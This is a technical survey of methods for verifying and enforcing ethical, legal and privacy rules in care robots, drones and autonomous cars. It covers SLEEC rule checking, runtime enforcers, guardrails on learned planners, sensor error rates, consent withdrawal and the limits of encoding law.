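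Ghosh and Smith have tried a similar approach on a drone. According to Drechsler and Plump, Ghosh and Smith classify the actions in an abstract model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, state the ethical requirements in temporal logic and run a model checker. The method allows for changes in the drone's surroundings and for several machines acting together. Combining deontic and temporal logic in this way is sensible, since an obligation usually has to be met by a certain time.

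Abstract state machines are a more practical notation. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems using Abstract State Machines* applies them to ethical requirements. Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) presented the paper in May at ABZ, a conference on state-based formal methods. An abstract state machine consists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make these changes". At each step, all the rules whose conditions hold take effect simultaneously. If one rule sets the drone's alarm to "on" and another sets it to "off" in the same step, the update is inconsistent and the machine can't continue. Running the specification can therefore reveal conflicting requirements, although a full search for them still requires a model checker.

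### Comparing the methods

A single machine may need several of these methods. Luckcuck recommends explicit, rule-based software for high-level decisions, because engineers can inspect and verify it, and learned components for tasks where rules work badly, such as recognising objects in images. For a delivery drone, a team might use an SMT solver for the route, a BDI agent for the pilot's decisions and SLEEC rules for the drone's behaviour towards people.

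| Method | What engineers model | What they can prove | Time and exceptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEC conformance | Control software as a timed state machine | The design does nothing that a rule forbids | Deadlines in tocks; "unless" and "otherwise" | Long deadlines slow the check |
| Temporal logic with SPIN | Decision software as simple processes | Every run satisfies the formula | Order of events; exceptions as extra conditions | A separate model that may not match the software |
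| BDI agent checking | The agent program itself, plus its surroundings | Decisions are right, given the agent's beliefs | Order of events; exceptions as conditions on beliefs | Minutes to hours for each property |
| Answer set programming | The regulations and an operator's answers | Which rules the answers violate, and the smallest fix | No time in the published example; exceptions as `not` | Checking every encoded rule against the English |
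| SMT solving | The mission and all layouts within set limits | No permitted layout leads to a violation | A limited number of steps; exceptions as extra conditions | Nothing proved beyond the limits |
| Ethical plan ranking | Plans labelled with the concerns they put at risk | The agent picks the least bad plan by the given ranking | No deadlines; exceptions follow from the ranking | Agreeing on the ranking and trusting the labels |
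| Consequence engine | Predicted outcomes of each action | The agent picks the action with the least predicted harm | Looks ahead by simulation; exceptions follow from the scores | An accurate simulation of people and surroundings |
| Deontic logic | Actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden | What the rules imply, including duties after a breach | Needs temporal operators for time; handles breaches directly | Specialist knowledge and few ready-made tools |
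| Abstract state machines | Requirements as conditional updates | Properties of every run, with a model checker | One step at a time, with clocks added by hand; exceptions as conditions | Writing the machine by hand |

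## From a verified design to a running robot

A model checker examines a diagram of the dressing robot's software, but the robot in somebody's home relies on compiled code, device drivers, a wireless network and machine-learning components. The robot described in the University of Toronto's *DressAssist* has cameras that track the user's limbs, software that detects distress in speech and facial expressions, and a smartwatch that detects falls. The design model replaces all of this with a few names, such as `UserFallen` and `userDistressed`.

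The tutorial by Ribeiro and colleagues ends with the check on the design. Engineers can then generate the robot's code from the checked design or run a second program that enforces the rules while the robot operates, and many robots will need both.

### Generating code from the design

RoboChart has had a code generator almost from the start. *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017) describes a tool that converts each element of a diagram directly into C++. The paper leaves a proof that the generator is correct to future work and suggests comparing the generated code with the CSP model of the same diagram. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) reports that RoboTool could generate C++ for state machines and controllers but could not yet deploy it automatically in ROS, the Robot Operating System, which passes messages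 between a robot's programs.

Calinescu and colleagues state that translating a verified model into code with existing tools ensures that the robot keeps the guarantees. That is true only if the translation is correct. If every trace of the code is also a trace of the design, a rule that allows every trace of the design also allows every trace of the code. Bans and deadlines carry over in this way, but probabilities don't, because two programs can produce the same traces with very different frequencies.

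Timing is the hardest part of that condition to meet. In the drone's model, reading a sensor takes no time. Real control code usually runs in cycles: it reads its inputs, works out what to do, sends its outputs and waits for the next cycle. (RoboSim, the RoboStar simulation language, describes software in this cyclic form, so it is closer to the code than RoboChart is.) Suppose the drone's cycle lasts *c* seconds, its vision software needs *v* seconds to find a person, and its loudspeaker takes *l* seconds to start. If the camera starts just after the software has read its inputs, almost a whole cycle passes before the drone looks for anyone. To sound the alarm within two seconds, engineers need:

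c + v + l ≤ 2

A half-second cycle, 0.4 seconds of vision processing and a 0.3-second loudspeaker delay add up to 1.2 seconds, which is within the deadline. With a one-second cycle, 0.8 seconds of processing and the same loudspeaker delay, the total is 2.1 seconds, and the drone can miss the deadline even though its design passed verification.

Software that runs in cycles can also miss events. If the dressing robot's user taps "no" on a touch screen and lifts their finger before the software next reads the screen, the refusal may never reach the program. The system has to store such inputs until the software has read them.

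Ye and colleagues generate their RoboChart animator from Isabelle definitions, using a translation proved to preserve the definitions' meaning. But the animator doesn't drive a robot, so engineers still have to verify the code that does.

### Enforcing rules during operation

Runtime enforcement doesn't depend on the robot's own code being correct. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, a program that runs beside the robot's software and intervenes when a rule applies. Its test case is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre. The robot operates under nine rules, and four computer scientists who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed them.

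SLEEC@run.time holds the rules as an abstract state machine, which a simulator keeps ready to run for as long as the robot operates. It works like this:

1. A monitor converts sensor data into the conditions that the rules use, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer runs one step of the rule model, which returns any obligations that now apply.
3. An executor converts each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's task manager.
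4. The task manager carries out those tasks in place of the ones it had planned.

For example, the robot normally shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the enforcer replaces that task with encouragement. If the robot has already encouraged them, it asks through its screen how they want to continue. If they also have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

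The robot has to reach a stable point before it can switch tasks safely. This is easy for a robot displaying exercises, but a dressing robot with a sleeve halfway up someone's arm might need longer than the rule allows.

Replacing tasks works well for duties, such as alerting a nurse, but it isn't enough to enforce a ban. To stop the drone flying home for five minutes, the task manager must also reject every request to fly home during that time, whichever part of the software sends it. SLEEC@run.time also treats any situation in which no rule applies as acceptable, so it doesn't protect against gaps in the rules.

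*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the rules into the robot's code. A programmer writes a default version of each task and a variant for each "unless" clause. In the paper's version of the curtain rule, the default opens the curtains, one variant refuses and explains why, and another warns the user and then opens them. When somebody asks the robot to open the curtains, it runs whichever version fits the situation. This makes the link between rule and code easy to inspect, but it gives no protection if the programmer leaves out a task's variants. The paper reports no experiments.

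### The enforcer may read the rule differently

Both systems use Troquard and colleagues' nested reading of exceptions, whereas SLEEC-TK tests the last exception first. De Sanctis and colleagues encode the drone's Rule4 for their enforcer, which would therefore require an alarm when the air is hot and nobody is nearby, while the design check would require nothing.

The difference could hurt someone in the rehabilitation centre. Suppose a patient finishes every repetition and then reports pain. "Fewer repetitions than expected" is false, so the nested reading never reaches the exception for physical problems, and the robot shows the next exercise. Under SLEEC-TK's reading of the same rule, the robot would suspend the session and alert the nurse. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* defends the order of the exceptions as a way to avoid needless interruptions,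 and leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. A team that checks a design with one tool and enforces its rules with another should compare the two tables of cases before the robot works with people.

### What the enforcement experiments measured

The developers ran 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer selected the expected obligations every time. The program ran on a workstation and communicated over Wi-Fi with a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with limited computing power. The delay between a change in conditions and the arrival of the obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104, while evaluating the rules took an average of 1.68 milliseconds.

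A test program supplied the conditions and replaced the robot's sensors and actuators. The expected answers came from the same nested reading of the rules that the enforcer uses. The tests are therefore good evidence that the software applies the rules as its developers interpret them, but they don't show whether a robot would detect that a patient was in pain.

To measure how the delay grows, the developers generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each. Evaluation time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Rule sets with around 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds, and a set the size of one published for a car, with 39 rules, took 15 milliseconds.

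A delay of 76 milliseconds hardly matters for rules with deadlines in minutes. It matters more for physical contact, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels almost four centimetres in that time, so fast physical safeguards belong closer to the motors.

The developers also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, and it responded correctly to each condition. However, the ARI version doesn't yet implement time limits. Most of the effort in a tock-CSP design check goes into those limits, so a team that relied on this version would need another way to enforce them.

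### A small verified component that can stop the robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) leave most of the robot's software unverified and prove properties of a small safety component that can override the rest. Their wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store. The safety component is a belief-desire-intention agent, like the pilot software described earlier. Its only plan is to stop the robot if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

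Every speed command from the navigation software passes through an intermediary program, which normally forwards it unchanged but sends a speed of zero instead once the agent has requested a stop. This intercepts commands more directly than SLEEC@run.time does, because the forbidden command never reaches the wheels.

Benjumea and colleagues proved two properties:

- Whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They used the model checker for agent programs.
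- While a stop is in force, the intermediary sends only zero speeds. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Neither proof depends on how the navigation software works, so the same approach could supervise a neural network. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm during each tenth of a second of delay. The agent also adds the belief that it has stopped as soon as it sends the command, so the first proof shows that the plan runs to its end but doesn't show that the brakes work.

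The second proof is about a Dafny model of a Python program, and the model may differ from the program. According to the description, the robot drives on when no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model it drives on only after a message cancels the stop. The proof holds for the model whether or not the program behaves the same way, so somebody still has to compare a small verified component with the code it represents.

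In simulation, the safety agent intervened often, even after the researchers adjusted the route planner to keep the robot away from obstacles. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. Both parts of the system used the same laser scanner and computer in these tests, so a single fault could disable both. The researchers intend to separate the two parts eventually.

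They also point out that stopping isn't always safe, for instance beside a hazard. This is a bigger problem for a care robot, because freezing with a garment around someone's neck could injure them, and stopping when its user falls does nothing to help. Safe-ROS is a good model for rules that forbid movement, but a rule about calling for help needs a component that can make the call itself.

### Neural networks and language models

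Some robots have no state machine to check. A neural network's behaviour depends on very many learned values, and a language model can write a new plan for every request. An engineer could draw a RoboChart diagram of what such a controller usually does, but a proof about that diagram would give little assurance about the controller itself.

Calinescu and colleagues propose using the rules in both training and operation. During training, developers label examples as compliant or non-compliant, such as falls where the user did or did not agree to a call. During operation, separate software called a guardrail monitors what the robot perceives and decides, and blocks actions that break a rule. The guardrail can rule an action out, whereas training can only make good behaviour more likely. The researchers give no figures for how well either method works.

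Their own example shows how easily a guardrail can differ from the rule it is supposed to enforce. They repaired the ALMI robot's rule about falls so that the robot could call for help when the user is unconscious, but they describe the guardrail as preventing a call unless the user assents or another emergency, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. Read literally, that would again leave an unconscious person without help, so the guardrail needs the same checks as the rule.

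A language model's plan is a list of steps, or trace, so a program can check it against the rules before the robot moves. Suppose an undressed user asks the dressing robot to open the curtains and help with a gown. The model's plan might be to open the curtains, fetch the gown and then dress the user. Unless the user is highly distressed, this breaks the curtain rule, which requires the robot to refuse within 30 seconds. In a compliant plan, the robot would tell the user that the curtains must wait, help with the gown, and then open the curtains.

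Checking one plan is much quicker than searching a whole design, but the result covers only that plan. The user may take off the gown partway through, so the program has to check again before each step. If the language model calls a step `LetLightIn`, a filter that looks for `CurtainsOpened` will miss it. Filtering the command to the curtain motor avoids relying on the step's name.

How much of the original guarantee survives depends on the kind of claim:

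| Claim about a robot with a learned controller | What it takes to guarantee it |
|---|---|
| It never performs a forbidden action | Every command passes through a verified filter, and the filter's readings are correct |
| It performs a required action in time | The enforcer can perform the action without the learned controller |
| It always has a permitted way to continue | The rules don't conflict, and a verified fallback is always available |
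| It performs a permitted action well, such as dressing someone gently | No rule filter can guarantee this |

### When users' wishes change

Developers can't know every user's preferences in advance. According to Calinescu and colleagues, *Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents* (Partis and others, 2025) explores robots that update their behaviour when they receive new information about norms. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson and Salas-Damian, 2025) also uses changing norms to guide a machine's planning. Calinescu and colleagues say it is an open problem how to keep the formal guarantees through such changes.

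Preferences already written into the rules are the easiest to accommodate. Under one rule, the rehabilitation robot should encourage a tired patient unless they prefer to exercise in silence. If the patient changes their mind, only the robot's reading of that preference changes, so a design check that covered both values remains valid.

An unforeseen preference needs a new rule. SLEEC@run.time lets people upload a revised rule model while the robot is running, without changing the robot's own software, although the experiments didn't time such an update. Uploading is the easy part. Before they do it, the team has several things to recheck:

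- **The other rules.** If one rule in a set of 21 changes, the pairwise check needs to cover at most 20 pairs instead of 210. Checks on the whole set, such as those for gaps, have to run again in full.
- **The design.** If the design stays the same, engineers need to check it only against the new or changed rule. If they alter the design, they have to recheck every rule.
- **Duties already in progress.** A robot may be halfway through a two-minute deadline when the rule that set it disappears. The team has to decide whether the old duty continues, ends or restarts under the new rule.

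*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example of the last problem. A system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile withdraws permission for this. One rule requires the tracking to stop, while another requires it to continue once it has started. The controller can't satisfy both, so it gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC detected the conflict in the rules, so the developers could fix it in advance. Testing the old and new profiles separately would probably have missed it, because the conflict arises only during the change.

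Calinescu and colleagues note that people may renew consent every few days or weeks, while a robot processes its sensor readings in fractions of a second. The robot therefore needs to store the user's consent together with when the user gave it and when it expires.

Other forms of adaptation change only the robot's estimate of a risk. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vazquez Flores and Calinescu, 2025) deals with garments that snag. Before the robot operates, a model checker derives formulas for the chances of various outcomes. During dressing, the robot uses its sensors and the user's feedback to update the probabilities that go into these formulas. Calculating the formulas with the new values is much faster than running the model checker again.

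As a simplified example, suppose a garment snags with probability *s*, each attempt to free it succeeds with probability *f*, and the robot calls a carer after two failures. The chance of needing a carer is s(1 − f)². With *s* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.8, it is 0.4%. If the robot has trouble with a tight sleeve and lowers *f* to 0.5, the chance rises to 2.5%, and it may be better to ask for help sooner. Rafiq and colleagues cover only snagging so far and leave the connection to the robot's low-level motion control for future work.

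### Dividing the work for the dressing robot

The design published by Getir Yaman and colleagues shows why the dressing robot needs several kinds of checking. Its software raises `DressingComplete` whenever it leaves the dressing state, even if the user has given up with one arm in a sleeve. The design can therefore meet the dressing deadline without the user being dressed, and only a check on the actual garment can detect this.

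After the user falls, the same design handles the support call and then opens the curtains without checking whether the user is dressed. The curtain rule doesn't prevent this because it applies only when someone asks for the curtains to be opened. The authors should first decide whether they want this behaviour. Open curtains might let a neighbour see that the user needs help, but they might also expose an undressed person on the floor.

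A reasonable division of the work would be:

| Matter | Prove on the design | Monitor or enforce during operation | Leave to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing within 60 to 120 seconds | The software chooses the right deadline for the room temperature | Measure the real time and check that the garment is on, but never speed up the arm to meet the deadline | Whether to continue if dressing is slow or uncomfortable |
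| Curtain requests | Every combination of dress and distress leads to the right answer | Block the curtain motor until the robot has a recent reading of whether the user is dressed | What counts as undressed or highly distressed |
| A fall | The software starts a call in time, including during dressing | Test the phone line and smartwatch regularly, and try another contact if the call fails | What help to send |
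| Abandoned dressing | The software asks about trying again and waits two minutes, without delaying a call about a fall | Record the user's answer and whether their consent to calls is still valid | Whether to try again |
| A snagged garment | The software always has a way to stop pulling and ask for help | Update the risk estimate and limit the force of the arm | Freeing the garment when the robot can't |

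The dressing deadline is the one most likely to cause harm if engineers enforce it too literally. In a cold room, the robot has only 60 seconds to dress the user, and an enforcer that treated this limit as absolute might keep pulling at a sleeve caught on someone's hand. The monitor should report the delay and let the user or a carer decide what to do, while still limiting the arm's force.

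## Where behaviour towards people escapes the check

Even if the dressing robot's rules are consistent, its design passes every check and its code matches the design, it may still open the curtains when someone is undressed, call for help after the user has said no, or refuse a request in a way that humiliates the user. A model checker could report all of this behaviour as compliant.

### When the robot misreads a person

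As with distress, the model checker takes the robot's reading of `userUnderDressed` as fact, whether or not it is right.

A rough calculation shows what this can cost. Suppose the user asks once a day, while undressed, for the curtains to be opened, and the robot fails to notice the undress 2% of the time. Over a year, that gives:

365 × 0.02 = 7.3

So a robot whose design passed the check opens the curtains while its user is undressed about seven times a year. Its log shows nothing wrong, because each time it wrongly records the user as dressed. The trace is `CurtainOpenRqt, userUnderDressed.false, userDistressed.low, CurtainsOpened`, which the curtain rule allows.

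The exception that opens the curtains for a highly distressed user makes this worse. Suppose the robot also sees high distress in a calm person 5% of the time, independently of its other mistakes. It then keeps the curtains closed for a calm, undressed user only if both readings are right, so the chance of exposure is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069

That is about 25 exposures a year, most of them caused by an exception meant to protect the user. Whether the exception does more good than harm therefore depends on an error rate its designers probably didn't know.

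A detector's overall accuracy can also be misleading when distress is rare. Suppose a user makes 365 requests in a year and is highly distressed during five of them. If the detector recognises 90% of real distress and raises false alarms on 5% of the other requests, it will produce an average of 4.5 correct readings of "highly distressed" and 18 false ones. Four out of five of these readings would be wrong, even though the detector is right on about 95% of all requests.

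These error rates are invented, because Getir Yaman and colleagues worked with models of the robots and their results contain no real ones. Undress is probably the easiest of these conditions to detect, because people can look at a picture and mostly agree on whether someone is undressed. Distress detection is harder even to test, since an observer may also misjudge whether someone is distressed. The recitals of the EU's AI Act list limited reliability among the main shortcomings of systems that infer emotions, and note that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Assent is somewhere in between, because software can recognise the word "yes", but a nod or a weary "if you must" is harder to interpret.

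Probabilistic verification is the best reply to this problem. Engineers give the model two variables, one for whether the user is really undressed and one for what the robot reads, and state how often the two differ. They can then ask PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, whether the design meets a limit such as:

P≤0.001 [ F (undressed ∧ curtainsOpen) ]

This means that a request has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending with the curtains open while the user is undressed. The model would leave out cases in which the user really is highly distressed. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the SLEEC language, which would let rule authors set such limits themselves.

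Engineers could use the same model to compare repairs. Leaving distress aside, adding a second detector that independently misses 2% of cases would cut the chance of exposure to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or about one exposure in seven years. But if the second detector misses half the cases that the first one misses, the chance is 0.01, or nearly four exposures a year.

Someone still has to measure the error rates. Even if a detector makes no mistakes during testing, it takes about 150 trials to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of cases, and about 3,000 trials for 0.1%. Each trial requires an undressed person in front of a camera, so the testing itself intrudes on people's privacy.

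Rule authors can also let the robot be unsure:

```
measure dressState: scale(undressed, unsure, dressed)

when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
  unless dressState < dressed then AskUser within 10 seconds
```

The user usually knows whether they are dressed, so asking them is an easy way to correct the camera. But the robot asks only when the detector's confidence is low, so it won't ask if the detector has high confidence that bare skin is a beige jumper.

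### When the user changes their mind

A person can agree to something and then withdraw their agreement before it happens. The corrected version of the dressing robot's fall rule requires a call within a minute if the user assents, but the robot reads that assent only once, at the moment of the fall. Suppose the user has agreed to calls in advance, falls, feels fine and says after 20 seconds that they don't want one:

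```
UserFallen, assentToSupportCalls.true, emergency.false,
(20 tocks), AssentWithdrawn, (25 tocks), SupportCalled
```

The rule doesn't mention `AssentWithdrawn`, so it allows this trace. A robot that respected the user's change of mind and didn't call would fail the check, because the rule's process allows at most 60 tocks without a call once the robot has read "true".

The rule about dressing has a similar fault, because its deadline has no exception for a user who has had enough.

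*Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) describes consent as a temporary, specific change to the norms, by which one person authorises another to use something of theirs. A yes-or-no measure such as `assentToSupportCalls` is neither temporary nor very specific. The dressing robot can send its support team sound and video, and someone who agrees to a voice call has not necessarily agreed to be seen on the floor. Separate measures for voice and video would solve that part of the problem.

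Handling withdrawal requires a change to the rule's process, using the interrupt operator △:

```
Monitoring1 = (60 ◀ (SupportCalled → Skip))
              △ (AssentWithdrawn → Wait(60))
```

The robot still has 60 seconds to call. If the user withdraws their assent within that time, the duty ends and a one-minute ban on calling begins. (The Trigger process also has to accept `AssentWithdrawn` at other times.) No clause in the SLEEC language produces this behaviour, so the language's designers would have to add one.

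Until they do, authors can shorten the gap between the reading and the call:

```
R1 when UserFallen then CallDue within 50 seconds
R2 when CallDue then SupportCalled within 10 seconds
   unless not assentToSupportCalls
     then not SupportCalled within 30 seconds
   unless emergency then SupportCalled within 10 seconds
```

The software raises `CallDue` when it is ready to dial, and the robot reads the user's assent at that moment. If the user withdraws assent, the robot can now miss the change for about 10 seconds instead of 60. Neither rule stops the robot from calling before the software raises `CallDue`, so engineers need a separate check for that. The robot also needs a way to end a call that has already connected.

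When a robot is giving physical help, even a 10-second delay in stopping is too long. Someone being helped into a sleeve may withdraw consent by pulling away, and the robot has to recognise this and stop at once.

### How the robot behaves while it complies

When an undressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, Townsend and colleagues have the robot reply that "the curtains cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed". This clearly explains the refusal, but it could be mortifying if a visitor is in the next room and the robot's speaker is loud. A robot that quietly suggested putting on a gown first would produce the same trace, ending in `RefuseRequest`, so the check can't distinguish between the two replies.

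Timing creates a similar problem. The robot has 30 seconds to refuse, so it complies with the rule whether it answers after one second or after 29. And if a user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to get their agreement to try again. It could ask once and wait, or ask every five seconds until the user gives in. Most people would call the second approach nagging, but both satisfy the rule if the user agrees.

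Authors can turn some of this into rules. They could replace `RefuseRequest` with `RefuseQuietly` when a measure called `visitorPresent` is true, or limit how often the robot may repeat a question. Touch is more awkward, because a response in SLEEC has to be an event. "Keep the force on the arm low throughout" is not an event, but this comes close:

`when ForceLimitExceeded then ReleaseGarment within 1 seconds`

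The rule takes effect after the robot has pulled too hard, so the arm's motor controller should still enforce the force limit continuously. Meeting that limit is also little evidence that being dressed by the robot feels respectful.

Townsend and colleagues don't expect to build empathy into a robot, because empathy depends on imagination. They think the designers need empathy, and that rules can capture some of a caring person's outward behaviour, such as asking permission before starting or checking that the room is warm. They also mention an objection to going much further, which is that a machine that imitates care may mislead the user about what it is. A warmer voice might therefore improve the robot's manner but also make it more misleading.

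Researchers could test whether people feel well treated by building several versions of the robot that produce the same trace but differ in volume, wording, speed and touch. They could then ask people who need help with dressing which versions they would accept. If acceptance varied widely between versions, the trace would be leaving out much of what matters to these people. Getir Yaman and colleagues instead asked their experts how easy the language and tools were to use.

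### When a "yes" is not a free choice

The rules use assent as a proxy for autonomy, which Townsend and colleagues define as the effective capacity to make one's own decisions about things that matter in one's life. People can say "yes" without exercising that capacity, for example because they are tired of being asked or didn't understand the question. This is a particular concern for the ALMI home-care robot, whose intended users have mild cognitive impairments.

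The best defence of proxies is that people can inspect and improve them. No engineer can test whether a robot respects autonomy in general, but a reviewer can examine how it asks for assent and object that the question is confusing. A team could also test the proxy by asking users the next day whether they had wanted each call. If users regretted 10 of the 50 calls they had agreed to, the team would know that assent was a poor guide to their wishes. This test wouldn't work well for someone who can't remember the call.

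*Normative conflict resolution through human-autonomous agent interaction* describes a case in which a user clearly refuses medication from a care robot. Despite the title, the interaction reveals the conflict between autonomy and preventing harm but doesn't resolve it. Doctors, nurses, carers and patients decide beforehand which principle takes priority, and the robot follows their written rules. The user can't change the outcome by explaining that the tablets make them sick, because the rules have no measure for the user's reasons.

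The paper gives each rule in English and then in SLEEC, and the two versions differ:

| Medication the user has refused | English version | SLEEC version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, moderately urgent | Wait two hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within one minute |
| Critical, not urgent | Wait two hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support at any time in the next two hours |
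| Not critical | Don't give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |

The rule in the second row sets a deadline where the authors wanted a delay, so "within 2 hours" lets the robot give the medicine immediately. In the last row, the SLEEC version leaves out the ban, so a robot that recorded the refusal and then gave the user the vitamin anyway would comply. A conflict check wouldn't detect either mistake, because the rules don't contradict each other.

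Giving someone medicine they have refused also raises a legal problem. In England and Wales, an adult with the mental capacity to decide can generally refuse treatment, even if this endangers their life. The rules contain no measure for capacity. It would be safer for the robot to call a nurse and not give the medicine.

The case is hypothetical, and the researchers had not yet consulted stakeholders about it. They propose a way to make such consultations fairer, based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Participants choose rules as if they didn't know what position they would occupy, so a doctor has to consider that they might be the patient. They cite experiments in which this made people's reasoning fairer.

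The veil reduces self-interest, but people can disagree for other reasons. Behind the veil, one person may still prefer safety to independence, while someone from a different culture may prefer independence. Townsend and colleagues warn that discussion can expose deeper disagreements than anyone expected. They also argue that handing a moral dispute to a machine doesn't settle it, since people will then dispute whether the machine's decision is legitimate.

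One practical answer is to let users choose between approved versions of a rule, such as a longer or shorter ban on unwanted calls. Engineers can check every version in advance. But someone still has to decide which versions to offer, and a rule that affects visitors or neighbours can't depend on the user's preferences alone.

### Why nobody can show that the rules are complete

Townsend and colleagues include a simple privacy rule that a robot should close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above. The exception assumes that nobody can see in from the street, but it fails if there is a block of flats opposite.

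The check for gaps could find this fault only if an author had stated the concern that a neighbour might see the user and added a measure such as `overlooked`. Passing the check therefore means only that the rules prevent the harms somebody has listed.

Townsend and colleagues expect the list of exceptions to a principle to remain open, and not only for lack of time. Following the philosopher John Horty, they argue that anyone who could list every exception could write them all into one rule, but the rule would be too long to learn or use.

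Teams can still estimate how much they have missed. Software inspectors sometimes use a method that biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose one group lists 20 concerns about a robot, another group independently lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's concerns, so it probably found about half of all the concerns there are, which suggests a total of:

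20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the groups have listed 25, so about five are probably missing. This estimate assumes that the groups think independently. If both consist of academics who live in houses, neither may think of the flats opposite, and the true total will be higher than estimated.

Another response is to build robots that can deal with situations their rules don't cover. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue that agents must go beyond the policies they learned in training and construct, evaluate and justify possible courses of action. This takes knowledge of norms, what is practical and the particular situation. A care robot with this ability might notice the flats opposite and close the curtains without being told.

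The more a robot improvises, the less of its behaviour a check on its design covers. A sensible compromise is to let it improvise only when that makes it more cautious. It could close curtains that the rules allow it to leave open, but would need a person's approval to open curtains that the rules require it to keep shut. This doesn't help when neither option is clearly the cautious one, as when a fallen user mumbles something that might be a refusal.

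### Laws that need judgement

Even the Dutch traffic rules, which should be among the easiest laws to encode, contain open-textured terms, whose application depends on judgement in each case. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* finds the rules fairly concrete, modest in number and slow to change, because strangers have to coordinate safely at speed. Yet drivers must keep right "as much as possible", avoid "unnecessary noise" and stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible".

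The most troublesome provision is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It applies to bad driving that no specific rule covers. It also adds an implied exception to every specific traffic rule, which in SLEEC terms is an unwritten "unless this would be dangerous or get in the way".

Police in California stopped a Google self-driving car for driving at 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone with a long queue behind it, under a law against impeding the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic". Google had limited the car to 25 miles per hour there for safety. A model checker would have confirmed that the car never exceeded the speed limit, but that check would not have detected that it was holding up traffic.

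The case against encoding such laws is that a formula replaces a judgement that should depend on the circumstances. Prakken mentions a Dutch court's remark that in a city like Amsterdam it is not unusual for people to cycle in the dark without lights. What a careful driver should expect therefore depends on local habits. Drivers also break rules in ways that most people accept, such as crossing a line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Prakken concludes that the law should guide an autonomous vehicle's behaviour but not solely determine it, and that checking a design in advance has limited value when nobody can predict the vehicle's surroundings.

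Prakken nevertheless thinks that engineers need a formal version of the law. Whether an action is legal often depends on which of several rules takes priority. For example, a police officer's signal outranks a traffic light, and a traffic light outranks a priority sign. An engineer can't work out the correct behaviour by looking at one rule at a time, and needs a formal specification to work it out reliably for the whole set. Lawmakers could use the same specification to find conflicts that their priority rules don't resolve. Prakken considers the technical problem of reasoning with conflicting rules and priorities essentially solved.

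*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) offers a way to encode part of a law without claiming to encode all of it. It separates evaluating the rules from gathering knowledge about the world. The rules can take a judgement such as "it is safe to overtake" as an input, which another part of the system has to supply. The judgement is still just as hard to make, but because it is an explicit input, engineers can test it separately.

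Engineers can also narrow down the range of cases that need judgement. Take the yellow light. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of v²/2a, ignoring reaction time. At 50 km/h, hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres and gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes about 32. This gives three cases:

| Distance to the light | Can the car reasonably stop? |
|---|---|
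| Less than 14 metres | No |
| 14 to 32 metres | It depends on the road surface, the passengers and the car behind |
| More than 32 metres | Yes |

A model checker can verify the car's behaviour in the first and last cases. The middle case still needs a decision, and the car has no time to ask anyone. A care robot often has time, so it can pass doubtful cases to a person. Partial encoding therefore seems more promising in the home than on the road, if someone is available to answer.

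### How much evidence there is

Most of the evidence for the method comes from small studies by the people who developed it:

| Study | What it covered | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Getir Yaman and colleagues, on the full method | Two robot designs | Five experts |
| Feng and colleagues, on checking whole rule sets | Nine rule sets | Eight specialists, all co-authors |
| The SLEEC-LLM trial, on explaining conflicts | Two sets of four rules | Two groups of experts |
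| The SLEEC@run.time experiments, on enforcement | One robot's rules, plus artificial rule sets | Four computer scientists, who reviewed the rules |
| *Normative conflict resolution through human-autonomous agent interaction* | One hypothetical care robot | No stakeholders yet |

Getir Yaman and colleagues don't list a carer, a nurse or anyone who needs help getting dressed among their five experts. Such people would not be hard to find, since over 80% of people in skilled nursing homes need daily help with dressing, according to a figure the paper cites. The ALMI project did better at the start, when, according to Calinescu and colleagues, it chose the robot's tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

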